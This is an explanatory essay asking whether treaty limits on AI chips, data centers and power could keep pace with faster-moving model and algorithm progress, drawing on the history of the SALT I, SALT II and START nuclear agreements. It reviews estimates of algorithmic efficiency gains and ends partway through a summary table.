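# Whether AI progress outruns treaty limits on chips, data centers and power

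## What a treaty could limit and how fast each part of AI changes

A treaty to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would commit the countries that build the most capable systems, above all the United States and China, to restrict some part of that work. No such treaty is in force. The idea became a more realistic political prospect in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as fearmongering, and that President Donald Trump indicated no interest.

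Any such treaty must limit something the parties can cap and can check on each other. It could limit the slow-moving inputs to AI (chips, the plants that make them, data centers and power supply), most of which take years to build or expand, or it could limit the AI models, which companies replace every few months. Construction is easier to check, but limits on it may not restrain AI much once engineers learn to get more capability out of existing chips and data centers.

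### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, at present usually a large language model that can also write code and operate software. These models are trained and run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs the best-known chips and Google designs its own, but few companies have the plants, called fabs, to manufacture them. The leading manufacturer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). AI companies install the chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. According to *AI data centers*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state.

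Satellite images do not show the other things developers need to build AI. These are data, mostly text; algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from that data; and researchers to improve both. AI models now do part of that research.

Training turns these ingredients into a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. Post-training adjusts the weights further, much of it by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), so that the model solves tasks and behaves as its makers want. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do this.

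"Compute" can mean either the hardware or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, which makes a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, the car's speed. Suppose an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A hundred thousand H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and a million would take about three days. A cap on chips therefore limits how fast a country can accumulate training compute, but a developer can still reach a large total by training for longer.

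A compute threshold is a total amount of training compute above which a developer must report a training run, submit to monitoring or forgo the run. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on what counts toward that total. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no standard exists, and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts activities such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

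### How long the physical parts take

Chip plants are the slowest item on the list, though they now take less time to build than they did. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* says TSMC's first Arizona plant took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production because of labor problems, soaring costs and cultural barriers, compared with about two years for its plants in Taiwan. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a figure of about three years for the same Arizona plant, presumably because its sources count from different milestones, and 1.5 to 2 years for the ones that follow. Demand can also bring dates forward. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC moved mass production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers pressed for it. Most recently, Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* describes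 a plant in the Taiwanese city of Tainan that TSMC announced in October 2026 and plans to have in production in the first half of 2028, around a year and a half later.

The supply of computing power can jump without any new fabs, however, because each new generation of chips can do more computation. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. These figures cover only one supplier in one quarter, but a treaty that counted fabs, or even chips, would have missed part of the increase.

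Data centers take less time to build than fabs. For sites of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range from start of construction to operation as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. By default it allows 150 days between a finished roof and the first live load, the usual time for fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the racks of chips. Because a finished shell is only about five months from use, negotiators would have to decide whether a freeze covers shells.

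The time needed to supply a data center with power varies. A new high-voltage connection can take years where the grid is full, but developers do not always wait for one. When the local grid could not supply Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Tennessee, the company brought in mobile generators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the sites in OpenAI's $500 billion building program, reports that the data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a substation that already serves a Foxconn factory there. A limit on grid connections alone would miss the generators, so inspectors would have to check how much power a site uses from all sources.

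### Whether "slow" is the right word

Some of this construction is fast. Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of the largest sites over time in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any AI chip's computing power in terms of the H100. Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, went from no capacity at the end of February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by October 19. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin went from none in late January 2026 to 450,000 in mid-April, though its buildings had been under construction for much longer. Meta's Hyperion project is slower. It was already on Epoch AI's list in December 2024, but Epoch AI expected it to have no working capacity until after December 2026, and then 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

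The record for computing power at one site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in late May 2026, doubling about every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth from 2019 to 2025, when the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. The record for electrical power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If both records describe roughly the same sites, computing power per watt at the top has been doubling about every two years, so a cap on electrical power alone would still allow some growth in computing power.

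Data center capacity can double in seven months even though each site takes two years to build, because companies start many sites at once, each larger than the last, and the openings overlap. The case for limiting inputs depends mostly on lead time, since a two-year build gives other countries two years to notice it and object. Fast growth also matters, because it means a great deal of capacity would be half-finished when a treaty took effect, and the parties would have to agree whether to let the owners finish it.

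There is also some reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers who once rented modest amounts of compute now depend on new data centers and new fabs, which lengthens the time between planning a model and deploying it. Epoch AI's list of future record-holding sites mildly supports that argument. It runs from 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling time of about eight and a half months, compared with seven in the recent past. But the list omits sites that companies have yet to announce, and a warehouse filled with chips in eight months could still change it.

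### How fast the models change

Companies replace models much faster than buildings. Epoch AI lists three 2025 releases in OpenAI's main series: GPT-5 on August 7, GPT-5.1 on November 13 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22 of that year, Opus 4.1 on August 5 and Opus 4.5 on November 24. The gaps between successive releases in each series run from four weeks to a little under four months. The pace held in 2026. Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by early September Epoch AI was testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

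Companies choose their own version numbers, so outsiders cannot tell from the number how much new training lies behind a release. Some releases may come from a fresh pretraining run and others from more post-training of an existing model, which has usually used far less compute. This is part of the difficulty for a treaty, since a model may become noticeably better with little change in recorded compute use.

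The most widely cited measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. It also does not mean that a model can do any two-hour piece of office work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have checkable answers, and the human experts lack the background knowledge of someone on the job.

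From 2019 through 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Forecasters close to the work had not expected this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low.

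The time horizon estimated for a single model is less reliable than the trend across models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of its tasks at the time were that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks took humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have biased the trend by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not test.

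In the year and a half that TSMC allows for its Tainan plant, a task horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 32-fold, while the largest data center, at its recent pace, would grow about sixfold. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a task twice as long may need more or less than twice the compute. Task horizons and data centers also grew together, so we can't tell from these trends what would happen to capability if construction stopped.

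### Limit the inputs or follow the models

One position is that a treaty need only limit inputs. It builds on the general case for governing compute, which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is quantifiable, detectable because large data centers are hard to hide, and excludable because a government can keep chips from someone in a way it cannot keep ideas. They also argued that the supply chain is extremely concentrated, with a handful of firms controlling steps that nobody else can readily reproduce.

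Later evidence is encouraging because it shows that outsiders can track a growing share of the world's AI computing power without any right to enter data centers. In late 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research institute Epoch AI, covered 13 American sites with about 15% of that computing power, using satellite images, public permits and other open sources. By September 2026 Epoch AI had reached 86 sites and an estimated 44%, and in November it published an estimate that put the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's. More than half of the world's AI computing power was still uncounted, and a treaty would need inspectors, or declarations from the parties, to find it.

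The other position is that a treaty must apply to models or their capabilities, because the amount of capability that a given input produces keeps changing. Amodei's September 2026 proposal leans toward this position, since it would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to internal models, logs and communications. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace "automated AI development", which also targets the research more than the buildings. Progress data give this position some support. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and from about April 2024 the best score on it rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Those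 are changes of method, though compute was growing at the same time.

Few people hold either position in its pure form. Sastry and colleagues did not claim that limits on compute would be enough, and they listed better algorithms among the weaknesses of their approach. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Those who want a slowdown had still not settled on a standard in September 2026. Leicht and Singer asked whether it should concern what models can do, how companies allocate compute, or how they divide resources between serving current models and developing new ones.

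### Four ways around a construction limit

The disagreement is about how far AI capability can rise without new chips, data centers or power plants. It can rise in four ways, the first of which is better algorithms. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute, and an inspector outside the data center would not see the difference.

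A second way is to run more inference. A trained model often does better on a hard problem when it can use more compute, and an operator can run many copies at once. Chips also become more useful for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A limit on new chip production would leave installed chips in place. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If a treaty had frozen the total at that point, these companies could in principle still have tripled their share by buying or renting chips from everyone else.

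The last way is to copy an existing model. A model's weights are a file, which a company can publish or a thief can steal. Without the weights, a developer can still train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and get some of its abilities for less than they cost the first time. Copying lets more people have something close to the best capability in the world, but it does not raise that best. In July 2025 Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen model that scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. Seven months earlier, the best score was 142, set by OpenAI's o1, whose weights OpenAI did not publish.

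## The 1972 limit on missile launchers and the warheads it left out

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, and in 1972 they limited the part that took years to build. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended with two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles and had no end date. Both countries kept to the launcher freeze but multiplied their warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

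### A freeze on silos and submarine tubes

In 1972, most intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood in underground silos, and submarines carried their missiles in launch tubes. Silos and submarines take years to build, and satellites can photograph silos, as well as submarines still in the shipyard. The *Interim Agreement* (1972, Federation of American Scientists copy) barred both sides from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. The two sides checked compliance only by satellite, without inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

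The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet silos. The Americans had 656 submarine tubes and could go up to 710, while the Soviets had 740 and could go up to 950, but only by retiring older launchers one for one. The negotiators also had to deal with half-finished work, as those of an AI treaty would, and they let each side complete the silos it was already building. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put the Soviet ceiling 91 missiles above what the Soviets then had.

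Both delegations knew the agreement had gaps. The United States dropped its demand for a ban on mobile launchers to get a deal, and only stated that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two sides failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy". They could replace old missiles with better ones, as long as a silo's dimensions grew by no more than 10 to 15%. No article limited the number of warheads on a missile.

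### What went into the silos

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. After the main rockets burn out, a small maneuvering stage turns, releases one warhead, changes course and releases the next. Some earlier missiles carried several warheads, but these all fell around the same target. A country that put MIRVs on its missiles could therefore threaten many more targets without building new silos.

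Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructed the Soviet ICBM force year by year from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defense official. His tables, which leave out older types, list 1,293 missiles in 1972, each with a single warhead. The Soviet Union fielded its first MIRVed missile in 1974. Multiplying the number of missiles of each type in the 1980 force by the warheads each carried gives about 5,450 warheads, if those that fall on the same target count as one. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of government briefing notes, put the American Minuteman force at about 1,100 warheads without MIRVs and 2,100 with them. Podvig gives about 2,200 warheads for all American ICBMs once the MIRVed Minuteman III was in place.

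| ICBM force | Launchers | Warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1972 | 1,293 | 1,293 | 1.0 |
| Soviet Union, 1980 | 1,398 | about 5,450 | 3.9 |
| United States, before MIRVs | 1,054 | about 1,100 | 1.0 |
| United States, about 1980 | 1,054 | about 2,200 | 2.1 |

On January 1, 1980, the US Defense Department counted 9,200 American and 6,000 Soviet warheads across all long-range forces, including submarines and bombers. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reprints those figures, though its own estimates are higher. Dividing the Defense Department's figures by the launchers and bombers that the two governments declared in June 1979 gives about 4.0 warheads per American launcher or bomber and 2.4 per Soviet one. The declared American total includes mothballed bombers, and excluding them would raise the American ratio.

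The launcher totals hardly changed. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers in both 1972 and June 1979. The Soviet Union had 2,358 when the freeze began, counting those under construction, and 2,348 in 1979, because it had given up 220 silos and gained 210 submarine tubes. The freeze limited launchers as its text required, but it did little to limit how many targets each side could hit.

Both countries were developing MIRVs before the freeze, so the freeze did not cause those programs. Soviet engineers began work on their MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970, and the American program was further along. The negotiators left MIRVs unrestricted partly because satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, but politics mattered at least as much. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* draws on the memoir of Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who called the two sides' incompatible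 proposals for a MIRV ban "ingenious and disingenuous". In an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, later described MIRVs as a relatively low-cost way to modernize missiles.

Henry Kissinger, who ran the policy from the White House, came to regret it. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes him as saying in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He later argued in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that multiple warheads had made counting launchers obsolete. When each missile carries several warheads, the side that fires first can destroy several enemy missiles with one of its own, so equal numbers of missiles no longer protect either side from surprise attack.

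A defender of the freeze can argue that limiting launchers still helped, because the number of warheads equals launchers times warheads per launcher. The Soviet Union would have had more warheads in 1980 if it had also dug several hundred more silos. It is hard to say how much the freeze prevented, since even the American briefing notes included the concession that "perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers".

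### Radars as an early warning of cheating

The ABM Treaty relied on construction time more directly. It allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), and a 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. A country could perhaps produce extra interceptors in secret, but they would be of little use without large radars to find and follow incoming warheads. The American government argued that such radars "take years to build" and are key to a nationwide defense (*Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review*, 1988, Federation of American Scientists). If a country began building them, its rival would have years to respond.

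The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, where they could detect an attack but do little to direct a defense of the interior. The negotiators also limited other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) caps the product of average power in watts and antenna area in square meters at three million. A radar with an antenna of 30 by 40 meters, the size of the transmitter on the main Soviet early-warning radar of the next generation, would reach that limit at 2,500 watts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. But the limit did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space.

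These radars were slow to build. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) records that the Soviet government ordered two of them in 1975 and that they began operating in 1984 and 1985, five years late. In 1979 the government approved another near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border. It faced northeast across Soviet territory.

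American intelligence found the radar in mid-1983. The ten-story structure had by then been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Soviet officials said it was for space tracking, which the treaty allowed. Photographs could show the radar's location and orientation but not its purpose. Pentagon officials feared it was the slow first step toward a nationwide defense, while the CIA thought it vulnerable to attack, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986).

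The real reason for building the radar inland seems to have been money. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) cites two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. By their account, a legal site in the far north had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defense minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to construction in October 1987, though the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to a year later. In 1989 Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to demolish the radar and admitted that it violated the treaty.

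The choice to limit radars worked fairly well. The United States found the violation before the radar could work, and the Soviet Union gained no usable defense from it during six years of argument. But satellites had taken up to four years to find one of the largest structures in Siberia, and the exception for space tracking gave Moscow a cover story. The dispute ended only when Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty badly enough to give up the radar. If the radar had taken one year to build, it would have been finished before the two countries had seriously begun to argue about it.

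### SALT II and the definition of a new missile

SALT II's negotiators tried to limit what the Interim Agreement had left unrestricted. They kept the ban on new silos and capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, falling to 2,250. The treaty, which The American Presidency Project publishes as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also barred both sides from testing or deploying new types of ICBM, except for one light missile each.

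This required a definition of "new". A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant, solid or liquid, from any ICBM flown by May 1, 1979. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it carries toward its targets) differed by more than 5%. The one permitted new type had to keep these measurements within 5% of the values it had reached by its twenty-fifth test launch, or by its last launch before deployment if that came earlier. SALT II also tightened the silo rule by capping the increase in a silo's volume at 32%, the result of a 15% increase in width alone. A 15% increase in both width and depth would have added 52%.

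The number of warheads per missile was now limited too. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more warheads than it had carried in flight tests, which meant four, six or ten for the three Soviet MIRVed types. The new light missile could carry ten, and submarine missiles fourteen. Each side could have at most 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, so those missiles could carry no more than 8,200 warheads in total. In some American intelligence projections, the Soviet Union would have had as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s.

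Because satellites still could not show what was inside a nose cone, the negotiators counted launchers by type. If one launcher of a given type had fired a MIRVed missile in a test, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever was in it. To close another loophole, they barred a test missile from practicing more release maneuvers than its permitted number of warheads, even if it released nothing.

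None of these measurements included accuracy. The Soviet R-36M, which entered service in 1974, had a typical miss distance of about 700 meters, according to Podvig, and a 1979 upgrade cut that to about 370 meters. Engineers mainly changed the guidance and the stage that releases the warheads, and left the body of the missile almost untouched. Because a smaller bomb can destroy a hardened silo if it lands closer, the improvement had about the same effect against silos as a sevenfold increase in explosive power. SALT II did not limit guidance, the part of this history that most resembles a better algorithm.

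American analysts also misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles. They estimated that the upgraded missiles would miss by 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners, working from their own tests, assumed 350 to 400. Podvig calculates that US intelligence credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy American silos that it barely reached a decade later, in 1991. The mistaken estimates helped justify a large American buildup. An input limit that does not restrict quality may therefore leave each side guessing how good the other's systems are, and a wrong guess can do harm even when both sides comply.

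SALT II never took effect. President Jimmy Carter signed it with Brezhnev in June 1979, but in January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never approved it.

### Counting the warheads themselves

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 finally limited each side to 6,000 warheads. The parties assigned a number of warheads to each existing type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number. A new type was generally assigned the highest number it had carried in a flight test. The treaty also set a minimum for some new types, based on how much they could lift, so that a country could not test a large missile with one warhead and add more later. If 40% of such a missile's throw-weight was 1,200 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle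 weighed 250 kilograms, it counted as carrying at least four warheads, even if it carried fewer. The START negotiators, unlike those of 1972, had also secured on-site inspections to check the declarations.

A later treaty, New START, counted the warheads actually on each missile and used a special rule for bombers. United States government (2019) data list 1,365 American and 1,461 Russian warheads on deployed missiles and bombers in March 2019.

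Negotiators took a long time to move from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, according to Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007). The SALT II talks, which began in November 1972, took more than six and a half years, and the START talks, which began in June 1982, took nine, including a Soviet walkout of more than a year. During SALT II alone, Soviet engineers fielded a generation of MIRVed missiles, began an upgrade in 1976, and had it in service by 1979. At the pace METR recently found, the length of task that AI models can complete would double about eight times during talks as short as SALT I.

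### How far the comparison holds for AI

Satellites can count data centers, as they could count missile silos in 1972, and owners can keep improving what goes inside either one. AI capability could therefore rise under a cap on data centers, much as the number of warheads rose under the Interim Agreement.

The comparison understates an important difficulty for an AI treaty, because MIRVs were hardware. Engineers had to design a releasing stage, build more warheads, usually build a new missile, and test it in flights that the other side could watch. The Soviet Union took about five years from the start of development to deployment. SALT II and START could both start counting a new capability when it was flight-tested. A better training method needs no new hardware and no visible test, and a developer can use it on every suitable chip it already has.

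Warheads also had a physical limit, because a missile can lift only so much weight. The average Soviet ICBM went from one warhead to about four in eight years. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how much capability better algorithms can get out of a chip, which is one reason a recent draft AI treaty would restrict research as well as chips. START's negotiators could assign each missile a number of warheads because weight roughly determined how many it could carry. A treaty can specify a chip's speed just as easily, but the capability of the models it can run also depends on methods that researchers have yet to invent.

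## How fast better algorithms cut the compute a model needs

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. Analysts usually express the rise as a yearly factor, g. If g is 3, then in a year a developer can match today's model with a third of the compute.

Estimates of g for language models range from about 3 to 60. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites that range and argues that regulators would have to keep lowering any compute threshold to catch the same dangerous models. Eventually, developers could train those models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Governments would have years to adjust if g were 3, but months if it were 60.

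### How analysts estimate g

The most direct way to measure this is to train a newer model until it matches an old one, then compare the compute each used. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with image-recognition models and needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

Doing the same for frontier language models would be very expensive, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Analysts therefore gather models that companies have already released, with their test scores, release dates and estimated training compute, and fit an equation to them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simple one:

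capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, and the yearly factor is

g = exp(Δb / k)

They estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.6 and GPT-5 about 2.65. Doubling the training compute therefore adds about 0.12 points (0.168 times the natural logarithm of 2). A year of better algorithms adds about 0.30 points, as much as two and a half doublings of compute, so g is about 6.

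*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. In both cases, leaving out an input distorts the result, so an analyst who misses some of the compute will attribute its effect to better algorithms. For example, a developer might use a large model to write training data for a small one. An analyst who counts only the small model's final training run will conclude that the developer has become much more efficient.

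### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The estimate of about 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured capability by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text, on three standard text collections. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers add parameters (weights) and training data. The researchers assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and data, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year. They then found the growth rates that best fit the models' losses.

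They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 6.1 months. The median halving time across versions was 7.5 months, and their headline figure is about eight months, which makes g about 3. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from a g of 64 down to 1.5. All the later estimates fall inside that range, so they conflict with this one less than their headline numbers suggest.

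At the median rate, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Developers' actual compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so most of the progress came from compute. The researchers warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, because they found no gain even half that large in their data and some improvements help only in very large training runs.

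Governments have mostly heard figures close to this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study, and estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows about five times a year. But loss captures only pretraining, so it misses most of what post-training adds, such as the ability to reason through a long problem or operate software. Companies have put much more effort into post-training since 2023.

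### Frontier models on many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues used test scores instead of loss, so their estimate includes post-training. Most tests are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail every question and later ones get nearly all of them right. So they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of model capability and test difficulty. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method.

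To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, so that any difference in performance must come from compute. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta and with four models each, so the estimate of g depends heavily on 12 models. The first Llama family implies a g of 5, Llama 2 implies 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The average k gives the headline figure of 6, but the confidence intervals for the three families together range from 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

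Other choices in the analysis also changed g. Estimating k from every model with a known training compute gave a g of 2.7 for the most capable models and 3.5 for the most efficient ones. These figures are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and this method counts some of the algorithms' effect as an effect of compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave a g of 20. Including distilled models, which the main analysis left out, lowered g slightly, to 5.

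By their estimate, the best models gained 0.55 points a year in total. Better algorithms would have supplied about 0.30 of that at constant compute, which is a little over half and a larger share than in the earlier study. The split depends on outside estimates of how much compute companies used. If analysts overestimate the compute of new models by more than that of old ones, the true g is higher than estimated.

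### Catching up with a level already reached

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher measured how quickly other developers can match a capability once somebody has reached it. Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

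Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that averages ten benchmarks into one index. For each score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year. An average using weights Scher chose by judgment was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

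Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba served as a check. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that did better on the tests and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh as much. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 47-fold in a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix. They got yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of 10, and considered the method unreliable. In one of their examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. xAI had used far more compute than it needed to, so treating the difference as one month's progress in algorithms would imply a yearly factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

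A critic commenting on Scher's post thought a similar problem explained the whole result. The critic said the makers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looked like a breakthrough. When Scher recalculated without those two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result, but still thought the change in the average was large for two data points.

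The critic also objected that the results varied too much to be trusted. They ranged from 2 at one score to about 30,000 at another, depending on which models happened to set the records. Scher agreed that no single number deserves much confidence, but replied that even the lower results were generally above 3. Of the 12 scores with enough data, 11 gave a figure above 3. Scher also accepted the critic's point that newer models may score higher partly because companies train with popular benchmarks in mind or because test questions leak into training data.

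Scher and the critic disagreed more seriously about reasoning models such as the newer Qwen, which wrote about seven times as much text as the older one to complete the same tests. Scher counts the switch to reasoning as algorithmic progress and expects the extra cost per task to be small compared with what a dangerous user would pay. The critic replied that reasoning moves part of the compute from training to inference, which matters for economically useful work. I think the answer depends on the type of limit. A threshold on training compute doesn't count the extra inference, so Scher's figure is the relevant one there. A cap on chips restricts both training and inference, so a model that needs seven times as much text per answer uses up some of the compute its developer saved in training.

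Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025 and trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some developer would match its score with 20 times less compute, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times less. The critic predicted about 13 times less.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly factor g |
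|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | about 3 |
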